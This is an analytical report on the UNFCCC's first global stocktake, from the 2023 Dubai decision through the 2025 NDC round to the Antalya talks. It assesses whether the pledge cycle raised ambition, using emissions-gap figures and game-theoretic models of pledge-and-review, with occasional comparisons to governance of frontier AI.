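Winkler and Akhtar published their synthesis report on 8 September 2023. It has 17 key findings, according to Climate Action's *Implementation must accelerate, to make progress towards the Paris Agreement Goals*. They wrote it on their own responsibility, with help from the secretariat, and the parties did not negotiate the wording, so the report could be fairly direct.

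UNFCCC's *Technical dialogue of the first global stocktake* (2023) found that the Paris Agreement had led to near-universal action and significantly lowered forecasts of future warming, but that the world was not on track to meet the agreement's goals. It estimated that emissions in 2030 under governments' pledges would exceed the level consistent with the 1.5°C limit by 20.3 to 23.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This excess, called the emissions gap, is more than a third of what the world emitted in 2019. The report also described an implementation gap, because the policies governments had put in place fell short of their own targets.

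To limit warming to 1.5°C, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, both from 2019 levels, and reach net zero carbon dioxide by 2050. Enough cost-effective options existed to close the 2030 gap, though many countries lacked the support to use them. The co-facilitators called for more renewables and for "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels", meaning those burned without capturing the carbon dioxide. They found that adaptation efforts were mostly fragmented, small in scale and unevenly spread between regions.

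Their treatment of equity was much less definite. They described the concept as "complex and multidimensional" and recorded that participants held diverse views, but identified a common view that equity should go together with rising ambition. Few governments would object to that, and it doesn't help any of them work out how much to pledge. The gap India had pointed to in 2018 remained at the end of the expert phase.

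Peringer and Rietig report that nobody challenged the synthesis report and conclude that all parties can be seen as having accepted it. In later submissions, however, some parties praised the report as balanced and scientifically sound, while others felt that it had gone beyond its mandate and had not fully reflected their disagreements. Governments were willing to tolerate a document they had not signed, even if they did not all agree with it.

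### From the experts to the ministers

The political phase started before the expert phase ended. The chairs of the subsidiary bodies held a consultation in April 2023, and in June the committee in charge of the political phase met in Bonn during the last technical dialogue, which confused some participants. In October, delegates met in Abu Dhabi for a workshop on what the final decision should contain. Winkler and Akhtar presented *Key findings from the Technical Dialogue of the first Global Stocktake* (2023) there on 12 October, seven weeks before the conference in Dubai.

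Under the 2018 rules, this phase centred on "high-level events" where political leaders would discuss the technical findings. Three took place in Dubai on 1 and 2 December, on adaptation, support and mitigation. According to COP28's *First Global Stocktake High-level Committee*, the speakers included 29 heads of state and government and 21 ministers. The committee then wrote up the key messages under its own authority and said they were not intended to reflect consensus.

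Governments worked out the outcome elsewhere. The rules required only that a decision or declaration refer to the results of the political phase, but the parties chose to negotiate a full decision. Sultan Al Jaber, the conference president, asked Barbara Creecy of South Africa and Dan Jørgensen of Denmark to lead ministerial consultations on the hardest points. In the last days, his team took over the drafting. According to the Third World Network, they met delegations separately, heard their reactions and revised the wording. These meetings focused on a few contested paragraphs, especially the one on global efforts to cut emissions. Governments saw the full text only in its third and fourth versions. They adopted the fifth on 13 December, after two days and nights of talks.

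This method helps governments agree, since each one only has to decide whether it can accept a sentence. It does less to make them work through 17 findings, and smaller delegations had little chance to see how the parts fitted together.

### What the parties agreed in Dubai

Decision 1/CMA.5, published in the UNFCCC's report of the Dubai session, has 196 paragraphs. The parties state near the beginning that they are "not yet collectively on track". They also acknowledge progress in lowering projected warming, from 4°C in some projections made before the Paris Agreement to between 2.1 and 2.8°C if the latest NDCs are fully implemented.

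They also accept the co-facilitators' figures for the necessary cuts and compare them with their own pledges. This is easiest to see if global emissions in 2019 are set to 100.

| | Emissions in 2030 | Emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with 1.5°C | 57 | 40 |
| NDCs | 98 | – |
| NDCs including all conditional parts | 94.7 | – |

Even if developing countries received all the support on which parts of their pledges depended, the NDCs would deliver about an eighth of the cut needed by 2030 (5.3 ÷ 43). The parties, including those with the weakest pledges, agreed to this finding by consensus. A collective finding is easier to accept because no government has to admit that the shortfall is its own.

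The parties could not single out any individual party, but they did criticise developed countries as a group. They noted "with concern" that these countries had not cut their emissions by 25–40% between 1990 and 2020, as the IPCC had earlier indicated they must. They also regretted that developed countries had missed their goal of mobilising $100 billion a year in climate finance, having mobilised $89.6 billion in 2021. Developing countries thus got some of the historical accounting they had wanted under the heading of equity, but no rule for sharing out future cuts.

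The best-known part is paragraph 28, in which the parties call on one another to contribute to eight global efforts:

- tripling renewable energy capacity and doubling the yearly rate of energy efficiency improvement by 2030
- phasing down unabated coal power faster
- moving towards energy systems with net zero emissions by around mid-century or well before
- transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems
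- speeding up low-emission technologies, among them renewables, nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen
- substantially reducing gases other than carbon dioxide, especially methane, by 2030
- cutting emissions from road transport
- ending "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies that do not address energy poverty or a just transition.

Comparing the decision with the co-facilitators' report shows what happened to the findings in between.

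| | Co-facilitators' key findings, September 2023 | Parties' decision, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts needed from 2019 levels | 43% by 2030, 60% by 2035 | Same figures |
| Fossil fuels | "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels" | "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" |
| Renewable energy | Scale up, with no figure | Triple global capacity by 2030 |
| Deforestation | End it | "enhanced efforts towards halting and reversing" it by 2030 |

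The parties kept the emissions figures but softened the wording on fossil fuels. A country can be transitioning away from oil for a very long time, whereas a phase-out ends with nobody using the fuel. The words "in energy systems" leave out other uses of oil and gas, such as making plastics. But the parties also dropped the word "unabated", so the sentence covers fuel burned with carbon capture too, although they encourage carbon capture in the next item. They also recognise that "transitional fuels" can play a role, a phrase that many people took to mean natural gas. Each side could interpret the text in a way it liked. Still, earlier conference decisions had covered only coal power and subsidies, so the mention of all fossil fuels was new.

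The political phase weakened some of the experts' findings but made others more precise. Governments were more specific about renewables than the experts' headline finding was. They added precision where they could agree, as they did on solar and wind power, which had become much cheaper.

None of the eight efforts is assigned to a particular country. The parties should contribute "in a nationally determined manner", taking into account their different circumstances, pathways and approaches. Tripling renewable capacity is a target for the whole world, so a government that adds none has not broken a rule. A similar declaration on AI might call for all frontier models to undergo independent testing by a certain date. Unless it also said which government was responsible for which developers, each government could leave the testing to the others.

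### What the decision asks of the next pledges

Some of the provisions about NDCs are among the paragraphs on mitigation, and the rest are near the end. The provisions vary a good deal in strength.

The parties again ask countries that have not yet revisited their 2030 targets to strengthen them, repeating a 2022 request, and move the deadline to the end of 2024. For the next round of NDCs, they "encourage" one another to set targets that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases and are in line with 1.5°C. They also encourage one another to align NDCs more closely with long-term strategies. In the same paragraph as the call for 1.5°C targets, they reaffirm that NDCs are nationally determined.

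The firmer language repeats existing duties, such as progression and the February 2025 deadline. Another, from the 2018 rulebook, requires each party to explain how the stocktake's outcome has informed its NDC.

The only binding link between the review and the pledge is the government's duty to explain how it took the Dubai decision into account. Even a government that ignores the decision has to write a paragraph of explanation, which journalists, voters and other governments can compare with its targets. The duty takes governments little effort, but without it only timing would connect the review to the pledge.

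The parties also added softer links between the stocktake and national pledges. They invited governments to present their NDCs at a special event under the UN Secretary-General, and asked the hosts of the Dubai, Baku and Belém conferences to encourage higher pledges through a programme called the Road map to Mission 1.5. They also set up two series of follow-up meetings, and argued about one of them for the next two years.

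### Where the process broke down

The secretariat's lessons report, published in May 2024, draws on 36 submissions, 20 of them from governments or blocs of governments. Almost all parties called the stocktake a success, but they were much more critical of how its phases fitted together.

The secretariat gives shares of parties instead of exact counts. "Almost all" means more than 90%, "most" means 71–90%, "many" 41–70%, "some" 10–40% and "a few" less than 10%. When a bloc made a submission, the secretariat counted every member. A point made only in the submission from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, would therefore count as the view of "many" parties. The shares show how much diplomatic weight a complaint has, but not how many governments arrived at it independently.

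Almost all parties said lack of time was a key bottleneck in the political phase, which lasted about six months, including the negotiation of the decision itself. The synthesis report was supposed to be the starting point for this phase, but it came out less than twelve weeks before the Dubai conference opened. Many parties said they had not had enough time to discuss what the findings implied, and a few said political bargaining over each party's priorities had replaced that discussion.

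Many parties also said that the technical findings did not fully inform the political phase, and that the expert discussions had made little use of material from the first phase. In their view, each phase had to some extent started afresh. Peringer and Rietig heard similar accounts from participants, many of whom had not known how the dialogues would relate to the final decision. The 2018 rules did not specify which findings the negotiators had to address in that decision.

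The high-level events also disappointed many parties, who said the events had not contributed meaningfully to the outcome. They took place during the negotiations, so negotiators had little time to use what the leaders said. Some parties thought the timing also made the events less politically significant. Most parties wanted future events to come earlier and to focus on making progress on difficult political issues.

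More time would probably help with some of this, because delegates who have had six months to read a report can debate its contents. It would help less with fossil fuels, where governments understood the finding well enough but disagreed because their economies depend on different things.

The proposed remedies also conflict. Peringer and Rietig recommend finishing the expert phase before the political one begins, while some governments proposed starting the political phase before the dialogues end so that it can last longer. Because the stocktake has to finish on a fixed date, lengthening one phase shortens another unless they overlap. Many parties suggested a compromise in which experts would deliver their synthesis earlier, for instance at the end of 2027 for a stocktake that ends in November 2028. That synthesis would leave out whatever scientists publish in the final year.

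The dialogues also clashed with negotiations and scientific briefings at the same sessions, and a country with three or four delegates could not attend them all. Many parties therefore asked for fewer events. Some wanted meetings between the regular sessions, but a few governments with small delegations preferred to keep everything together because extra meetings are also a burden for them.

### The dispute over the follow-up dialogue

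In Dubai the parties had created a "United Arab Emirates dialogue on implementing the global stocktake outcomes". Its name refers to the outcomes in general, but the paragraph that created it is under the heading "Finance". Some governments concluded that the dialogue was about money for developing countries, while others wanted it to follow up all the outcomes, including the energy goals.

The parties planned to agree on the rules in 2024 and hold the dialogue from that November until 2028. Instead they argued about its scope until the Belém conference, where they adopted decision 3/CMA.7 on 22 November 2025. (UNFCCC's *Follow-up to the first global stocktake* mistakenly dates the end of the talks to November 2026.) Under the compromise, set out in UNFCCC's report of the Belém session, participants share experience of implementing the stocktake's outcomes, "including with a focus on" finance,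 training and technology, wording that both sides can read as reflecting their position.

The dialogue governments agreed on for carrying out the first stocktake's results is much smaller than originally planned. It consists of two meetings, in June 2026 and June 2027, and a ministerial round table in November 2027. Its summary reports must be factual and non-prescriptive. The delay mattered more than the wording, because the new pledges (NDCs) had been due in February 2025 and the dialogue came too late to help governments write them. Its reports will go into the second stocktake instead.

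The other follow-up series, an annual dialogue on how governments were using the stocktake's results to prepare their NDCs, caused less trouble. It met in 2024 and 2025, while many governments were writing their NDCs. The parties decided in Belém to end it in June 2026 and to consider reviving it after the second stocktake.

### What will change in the second stocktake

The parties also missed their November 2024 target for improving the stocktake process itself. Negotiators put square brackets around text they have not agreed on, and on 19 November a draft from the Baku conference, UNFCCC's *Matters relating to the global stocktake* (2024), was still in brackets, including a line recalling the Paris Agreement.

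Decision 3/CMA.7 also settled on modest changes to the stocktake process. The parties asked the chairs of the subsidiary bodies to ensure "sufficient time" for each phase, particularly the political one, and allowed for work between regular sessions. They encouraged scientists to supply more evidence from developing countries, and the convention's committees to shorten their reports where they could without losing quality. The next co-facilitators should give more attention to international cooperation, the harm climate change has already done, and the side effects of climate policies on other countries' economies.

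The three phases and the ban on singling out individual parties remain as they were in 2018. The parties did not set an earlier deadline for the synthesis report or require negotiators to respond to its findings. The chairs will have to find the extra time within a timetable that still ends in November 2028.

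## Did the stocktake raise the next round of pledges?

The NDCs due in February 2025 were the first that governments wrote after a global stocktake. Most governments eventually submitted one and said that the stocktake had informed it. But the new targets barely changed the forecast for global warming.

### When the pledges arrived

Few governments met the deadline. Four months later, on 19 June 2025, UNFCCC (2025) recorded 28 parties with new or updated NDCs, so at most one party in seven had been on time. Only 23 of the 28 had set a target for 2035. The total number of parties with new or updated NDCs reached 122 in the COP30 decision that November. Drafts of the overall deal in Antalya, which UNFCCC published during the talks, put it at 163 on 9 November 2026 and 167 on 18 November.

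These totals make the rush before COP30 look bigger than it was, because the EU and its 27 member states count as 28 parties but submit one NDC between them. In the weeks up to 9 November 2025, 49 parties submitted 22 NDCs, according to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers*. For the same reason, the 122 parties at COP30 had submitted about 95 NDCs.

Late pledges also delayed evidence on whether the cycle was working. When the secretariat first added up the new NDCs in 2025, so many were missing that it had to model the missing ones. It updated the estimate with the NDCs received by 9 November, which covered 69% of global emissions. Its next synthesis came out in October 2026, 20 months after the deadline, and still covered only 71%.

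### What the new targets add up to

Three organisations published estimates in October and November 2026. Two of them give the result as a percentage cut by 2035, but they use different base years and compare the cut with different goals.

The climate secretariat based its figures on 154 countries' NDCs. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that these plans would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% if countries also meet the targets they made conditional on support. Scientists say limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels.

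In its latest yearly report on the emissions gap, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the new NDCs would cut emissions by 11–15% from 2025 levels by 2035, compared with the 45% needed. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of that report.

| | UNFCCC synthesis | UNEP report |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 2019 | 2025 |
| Cut by 2035 under the NDCs | 6–9% | 11–15% |
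| Cut needed by 2035 | about 60% | 45% |
| Goal behind the needed cut | Limit warming to 1.5°C | Peak at 1.7–1.8°C, then return to 1.5°C by 2100 |

Most of the difference between the two estimates of the NDCs comes from the base year. Global emissions grew by about 0.8% a year over the past decade, so they were roughly 5% higher in 2025 than in 2019. A cut of 11–15% from 2025 levels is therefore the same as a cut of about 7–11% from 2019 levels, which is close to the secretariat's range. *The new NDCs for 2035*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, gives a cut of 8–9% from 2019 levels, or 11–12% with conditional targets. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from assumptions about countries without a 2035 target.

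The necessary cuts differ for another reason, a change in UNEP's goal. Measured from 2019 levels, UNEP's 45% would be about 42%, well below the secretariat's 60%. Until 2025, UNEP compared pledges with a path that held warming to 1.5°C or exceeded it by less than 0.1°C. It no longer thinks that path is achievable, so it uses the lowest overshoot it believes is still possible.

This makes the gap look more than a third smaller without any government promising more. If governments fully implement their NDCs, including the conditional parts, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above the new path, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one.

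UNEP had a good reason for the change, since a path that nobody can still follow is little use for planning. The new path is also harder in some respects, because it requires emissions to fall by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0% a year under the old benchmark for 2030, and requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere this century. UNEP is unsure whether that much removal is possible. But readers who compare this year's gap with last year's could mistake the effect of the new definition for progress. A review of AI commitments could mislead people in the same way if it measured governments against the best outcome still available, because each missed opportunity would lower the standard.

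Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who assess governments' climate targets, avoids the base-year problem by converting pledges into temperatures. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, unchanged from the previous year's projection. Warming would reach 2.7°C under current policies, so meeting the targets would require governments, taken together, to do very little beyond what they are already doing.

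The method partly explains why the difference is so small. If a country's target allows more emissions than its policies are forecast to produce, the researchers use the forecast instead. Such a target therefore adds nothing to the result, even if the NDC satisfies the treaty's other rules.

Long-term targets make a bigger difference. Adding those that governments have submitted or made binding, such as net zero by mid-century, lowers projected warming from 2.6°C to 2.1°C, slightly below last year's 2.2°C. The ratchet was supposed to turn these distant aims into nearer targets, which governments find harder to promise because they may still be in office when the targets fall due.

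### Further cuts at the same speed

Most governments can still present their new NDC as a progression, because a 2035 target will usually set emissions lower than a 2030 target. A country whose emissions fall by the same amount every year can announce a bigger total cut each round.

By late March 2026, more than 130 countries had submitted new NDCs, covering nearly 75% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. According to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the yearly cuts these NDCs imply are no larger than those under the earlier 2030 targets.

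UNEP's totals for all emissions fit this. Under the NDCs, emissions fall by 5–8% between 2025 and 2030, and by a further six or seven percentage points by 2035. On UNEP's overshoot path, they fall by 18% in the first five years and by a further 27 points in the next five. Pledges that cut emissions at a steady pace fall further behind in each round because the required cuts get larger.

The ICJ held that successive NDCs must become more demanding. It did not say whether a larger total cut at the same yearly pace is enough, and the rulebook has no provision on this either. If it is enough, governments can meet the standard by setting a later target year.

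### How much of the change is due to the United States

The United States submitted an NDC in December 2024, a month before President Trump returned to office. He began withdrawing the country from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The IEA, UNEP and the climate secretariat have since removed the US pledge from their totals.

In 2025, the secretariat first estimated a cut of 10% by 2035, four percentage points more than its October 2026 figure. Between the two estimates, the United States left the Paris Agreement, and the secretariat received NDCs from many countries whose pledges it had previously modelled.

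By a rough calculation, the US withdrawal alone could explain the fall. The United States produces about a tenth of global emissions, and its pledge would have cut its own emissions by more than half from 2019 levels by 2035. Without that pledge, the global cut shrinks by about five percentage points if US emissions stay level, and by less if they keep falling for other reasons. The lower total is therefore weak evidence that the remaining parties promised less than the secretariat had expected.

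The effect on temperature is smaller. UNEP now projects 2.6°C of warming if countries do what their NDCs promise, about 0.1°C more than it did a year ago. UNEP attributes the increase to the US withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, as quoted in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Anne Olhoff, the UNEP report's lead author, said the change in US policy would probably add a tenth of a degree by 2100. Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of removing the US targets at 0.06–0.07°C. The two estimates agree but aren't independent, because UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's data.

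Climate Action Tracker excluded the United States in its 2025 update, and UNEP and the secretariat did so in 2026. Someone who reads the headlines in order could easily count the same withdrawal two or three times.

UNEP has also substantially revised its estimates of past global emissions, which creates the same difficulty as Brazil's baselines. Its 2025 report put 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. The 2026 edition gives 58.4 billion tonnes for 2025, 0.1 billion less than in 2024, which implies a 2024 figure of 58.5 billion. The estimate for 2024 has therefore risen by 0.8 billion tonnes, eight times the change in emissions from 2024 to 2025.

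The effect of the new NDCs themselves is easier to see in last year's numbers. Between its 2024 and 2025 reports, UNEP lowered its warming projection under full implementation from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of this 0.3°C drop to changes in method and expected the US withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C, which leaves about 0.1°C for other countries' new pledges. Climate Action Tracker's projection stayed at 2.6°C, which suggests an even smaller effect. A different model or a revised inventory could hide effects this small.

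The US withdrawal thus accounts for much of the deterioration since 2025, but the pledges would have been far from enough even if the United States had stayed. A pledge cycle for frontier AI would be more vulnerable to such a withdrawal, because so few countries have companies that build frontier models. If the United States or China left, the remaining pledges would leave out a large part of what the agreement was meant to cover.

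### Whether governments used the stocktake

Governments were much more willing to cite the stocktake than to raise their targets. UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* covers the 143 parties that had submitted new NDCs by 1 June 2026. Of these, 90% indicated that the first stocktake had informed their NDC, and 83% explained how, although the rulebook requires every party to do so.

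The secretariat also counted the subjects that came up. Emissions cuts were the most common, at 76%, followed by finance, technology and training at 49% and adaptation at 29%. International cooperation came to 11%, and the harm that climate change has already done to 8%.

The secretariat's 2026 synthesis found "positive uptake" of the stocktake's outcomes, and the hosts in Antalya wanted the parties to recognise this finding in their overall deal, according to a draft of 16 November. The finding fairly describes what the NDCs contain, but a mention of the stocktake's outcomes in an NDC is weak evidence that they influenced the pledge. A government that already planned to build a lot of solar power because it is cheap can cite the Dubai goal of tripling renewable capacity without changing its plan.

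In a study for the German Environment Agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026) tried to address part of this problem by sorting 75 NDCs, from countries with 81% of global emissions. It distinguished pledges that explicitly use the stocktake as a guide from those that cover the same themes without naming it. The distinction helps show how far the Dubai decision provided a common vocabulary. It can't show what caused a policy, because a government might follow the decision without mentioning it, or mention it only as a courtesy. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare what each government intended before Dubai with what it pledged afterwards, but governments rarely publish early drafts.

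The stocktake's influence on targets was probably limited. If it had led many large emitters to raise their targets well above what they had planned, the yearly pace of cuts would probably have increased, but the IEA found no increase. The stocktake may still have helped in ways that emissions totals don't show, for instance by giving a small ministry a checklist or an environment minister an argument to use in cabinet. C2ES's *Delivering on the Targets and Signals from the First Global Stocktake* (2026) described overall progress towards the treaty's goals as "incremental" and called on the parties to follow up the stocktake's targets, partly by carrying out the new NDCs.

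### The request to strengthen targets early

The parties had also tried to raise pledges between rounds. In Glasgow in November 2021, they asked one another to revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2022 and strengthen them as necessary to match the treaty's temperature goal. Most governments had only just updated those targets, so the request was a fairly direct test of whether they would update them off schedule.

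The response was poor. By late September 2022, 24 countries had submitted new or updated NDCs since Glasgow. That autumn, UNEP estimated that the changes cut projected 2030 emissions by about half a billion tonnes, less than 1% of the total.

Australia made one of the larger changes. It had promised to cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels, and a new government raised the figure to 43% within weeks of being elected in May 2022. Brazil corrected its target in 2023, also after a change of government. The treaty let both governments act straight away, and the Glasgow request gave them a good occasion to do so, but the elections probably mattered more.

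The wording made the request easy to ignore. It left room for "different national circumstances", named no country and didn't require a government that kept its old target to give a reason. When the deadline passed, the parties set another for the end of 2023, and then another for the end of 2024. Governments that had ignored the first deadline could reasonably expect no consequences for ignoring the next. In Antalya, the hosts' draft of 19 November, published by UNFCCC, instead urged parties to "strive to overachieve" their targets, which would have left the pledges themselves unchanged.

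Off-cycle requests matter more for AI than for climate, because five years is a long time to wait for new safeguards against a dangerous model. The Glasgow experience suggests that few governments update early when they have only the right to do so and a general invitation. Drafters could at least require each government to reply by a set date with either a new pledge or reasons for keeping the old one.

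### From more than 4°C to about 2.6°C

Supporters of the Paris Agreement can point to a better long-term record. According to the 19 November draft, some projections before Paris showed warming of more than 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C if governments fully carry out their current plans. The draft presents this as significant collective progress and states that the Paris Agreement is working.

The comparison is a little generous, because the high projections from before Paris mostly assumed no new climate policies, while the figure of 2.6°C assumes that governments keep their promises. A fairer comparison uses the policies now in place, which lead to 2.7°C according to Climate Action Tracker and 2.8°C according to UNEP. Both figures are still more than a degree below the highest projections, so the improvement doesn't depend only on promises.

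Projected warming under the pledges has changed much less. The secretariat estimated 2.7°C for the first set, in 2015, and estimates for the current set are 2.6°C. The exact difference means little because the models differ, and the US withdrawal has raised the current figure. Still, most of the fall in projected warming seems to have come from countries adopting policies that roughly match their early promises, and much less from the rising promises that the ratchet was supposed to produce.

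Technology explains much of the improvement in policy. UNEP found that solar and wind power had grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuels had grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. According to Climate Action Tracker, clean sources met all of the growth in global electricity demand in 2025. German subsidies and Chinese factories had already made solar panels much cheaper before the Paris Agreement. Governments also have reasons other than climate to build renewables. The recent closure of the Strait of Hormuz, for example, exposed countries that depend on imported fuel.

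UNEP cites evidence that domestic climate policies also affect emissions. Global emissions have grown about half as fast over the past decade as they did between 1990 and 2016. Over the decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Nearly all of these countries took part in the same pledge cycle, so the cycle cannot explain the differences. Economic growth, energy resources and national politics are more likely explanations.

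The treaty may still have helped clean technology spread. It gave almost every government a reason to write a climate plan and gave investors an indication of where policy was likely to go, though we can't know what would have happened without it. Timing does provide some evidence about the stocktake. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective climate action has "essentially stalled" for five years, a period that includes the entire first stocktake and the pledges that followed. Renewable energy continued to set records during those years.

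A defender of the cycle could reply that flat pledges were a respectable result in these years. The United States left the agreement, and Climate Action Tracker accuses Canada and New Zealand of rolling back their climate policies. Even so, 167 parties submitted new NDCs, and some might have promised less or nothing without the stocktake's schedule and publicity. This is plausible, particularly for governments that dislike standing out, but there is no good way to tell whether pledges would otherwise have been weaker.

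UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. A round of pledges takes five years, so a round in which emissions stay level adds about as much warming as the 2025 NDCs were supposed to avoid.

### Antalya and the start of the second stocktake

The parties have since struggled even to agree to repeat what they said in Dubai. At COP30 in Belém they reached no consensus on fossil fuels or deforestation. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that the Brazilian hosts instead announced they would develop a roadmap on each subject outside the formal negotiations and report on both at COP31. In Bonn in June 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026), negotiators failed to agree on how to scale up emissions cuts, and many countries complained of "coordinated attacks" on science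 by people with fossil fuel interests.

The hosts of COP31 hoped to end the conference with an overall political deal called the Antalya Pact. The EU wanted the pact to mention the transition away from fossil fuels, the best-known result of the first stocktake, and according to Chatterjee and Kung, it threatened to walk out if the pact did not. Many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weaknesses on adaptation finance and on trade measures such as the EU's carbon border charge, but they would not accept the EU's demand. The conference closed on 22 November, two days late, without the pact.

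Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy network often critical of rich countries, blame the EU's brinkmanship. But the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries also rejected the final text. In their view, accepting it would have let the stocktake's main conclusion on energy drop out of the conference's central document after only three years. In both accounts, the cycle has the same weakness, which is that agreeing to the Dubai wording by consensus did not commit any party to supporting it again.

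The draft pact, which was not adopted, expressed deep concern that warming was set to peak above 1.5°C and would have created a high-level dialogue in 2027 on the science of overshoot. The parties also failed to agree on their work programme for raising ambition and cutting emissions this decade, so it moves to the next session's agenda. They did adopt decisions on climate finance, adaptation, and support for workers and communities affected by the shift to clean energy.

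The second stocktake began during the same conference, on 18 November, while governments were still arguing about the results of the first and about whether the IPCC's next reports should be ready in time for the second.

The first stocktake took its benchmarks for emissions cuts from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. In its report, UNEP now calls the scenarios in that assessment outdated and replaces them with new ones, which will also inform the IPCC's next assessment. If that assessment misses the 2028 deadline, the experts can still use the new scenarios, because governments and researchers may submit other evidence. But a government that dislikes the results could object that the IPCC has not yet assessed the scenarios.

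## Why pledges rise, stall or are held back

After the first stocktake, nearly every government submitted a new pledge, but the yearly pace of promised cuts did not increase. Governments' incentives can explain both results.

A country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world. Countries that do nothing benefit too, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. For all but a few very large emitters, a country's own emissions also make almost no difference to the climate damage it will suffer. Anyone who expects pledges to rise has to explain why governments would do more than narrow self-interest suggests.

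### Reasons to pledge more

Pledges may rise or stall because governments respond to each other. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, distinguish two forms of reciprocity. In negotiations, governments exchange promises, so one country's offer can draw out another's. Afterwards, they can punish a country for breaking its promise by withdrawing something it values. Trade treaties use both forms, since a country that breaks the rules can lose access to its partners' markets. Punishment works badly in climate policy, because a government that stops cutting emissions to punish a free-rider harms everyone, including itself. The threat may not be believable either. The EU had already committed to deep cuts, and domestic politics made it unlikely to do less if others failed, so it had little to bargain with.

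Governments also answer to people at home. Keohane and Oppenheimer describe climate diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with other states and with its own voters and industries at the same time. They list five reasons for a government to act, apart from concern for future generations:

- to achieve something else at home, such as cleaner air
- to satisfy domestic groups that want climate action
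- to get emissions cuts from other countries in return
- to earn general goodwill abroad, which may help a small state when it asks for aid
- to build an international reputation that it can use in domestic politics.

Only the third involves a government cutting emissions in exchange for cuts by others. The rest can lead a government to raise its pledge even if no other government responds. A treaty can help here even without enforcement, because campaigners can hold a government to what it promised internationally. Human rights groups have used unenforceable treaties this way, with mixed success.

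Peer pressure and campaigning both need clear promises and good information, and Keohane and Oppenheimer thought the Paris Agreement provided too little of either. They expected many governments to use its vagueness to do as little as possible. In their view, the process could settle into a good outcome, in which emerging economies make substantial emissions cuts and rich countries help pay for them, or a bad one, in which both groups only pretend to do so.

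Hale (2020), in *Catalytic Cooperation*, is more hopeful because he disputes that free-riding is the main obstacle. He argues that many countries lack a reason to start, and that this can change. Cutting emissions often benefits the country itself, for example through cleaner air or less dependence on imported fuel. Countries also differ in how much they care about the climate, so some will go first, and their spending makes it cheaper for the rest to follow. In Good Authority, a political science site, Hale gives the example of renewable energy, where early investment by California and Germany lowered prices until wind and solar could compete with fossil fuels.

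Suppose a solar park would save a country $10 million in fuel and health costs, but building it would take $14 million. The government turns it down. If demand elsewhere brings the price down to $9 million, the government builds the park without needing a promise from anybody.

On this account, a five-yearly pledge is useful because it makes governments look at the costs again. Reviews help them learn from each other, and a government that promised little when solar power was expensive can promise more once it is cheap. Hale accepts that the agreement cannot force laggards to act, and he expects fossil fuel industries and the countries that rely on them to resist harder as the transition threatens their survival. The theory also explains why action increases better than it explains why pledges do, since a government would build cheap solar power whether or not it had included it in an NDC.

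### Smaller pledges from more countries

*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) compares Kyoto and Paris using a mathematical model. Every country gains equally from a tonne of emissions avoided anywhere. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply as a country cuts more, and investment in renewables lowers that cost later. Countries can negotiate over emissions but not over investment. They differ only in their energy needs and starting technology.

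Harstad measures a pledge, *x*, as the cut a country promises beyond what it would make without a treaty. Leaving out the value of future agreements, a country's gain from the treaty is

U = α × (sum of the other countries' pledges) − (β/2) × x²

where α is the benefit of one more unit of cuts by somebody else and β sets the cost of the country's own. The country's own pledge appears only as a cost because it already makes the cuts that are worth making for its own sake.

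In Kyoto-style bargaining, negotiators agree on a package, and each country's promise depends on the others'. Harstad assumes that this leads each country to give every other country's interests the same weight as its own. Under pledge-and-review, each country names its own figure, and the others can only object and delay the deal. Since no government knows exactly how long the others would hold out, it takes some account of their interests, but less than in joint bargaining. If *w* is the weight it gives them and *n* is the number of countries taking part, each one pledges

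x = w × (n − 1) × α/β

With joint bargaining, *w* is 1. Under pledge-and-review it is lower, and Harstad finds that it is less than a half under reasonable conditions. So for a given group of countries, pledges and investment are lower than under joint bargaining and everyone is worse off, as critics of the Paris approach had feared.

The result changes when countries can choose whether to join. If α and β are both 1 and four countries bargain jointly, each pledges 3, at a cost of 4.5. A country that leaves saves that cost, but the other three each lower their pledges by 1 because they no longer take its interests into account. It loses only 3 from those cuts, so it is better off leaving. With three countries, the saving and the loss are both 2, so no country gains by leaving. In general, countries stay as long as *n* is no more than 1 + 2/*w*.

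| Weight on others' interests | Total pledged if exactly ten countries must take part | Countries that join by choice | Pledge by each | Total pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint bargaining) | 90 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 42 |

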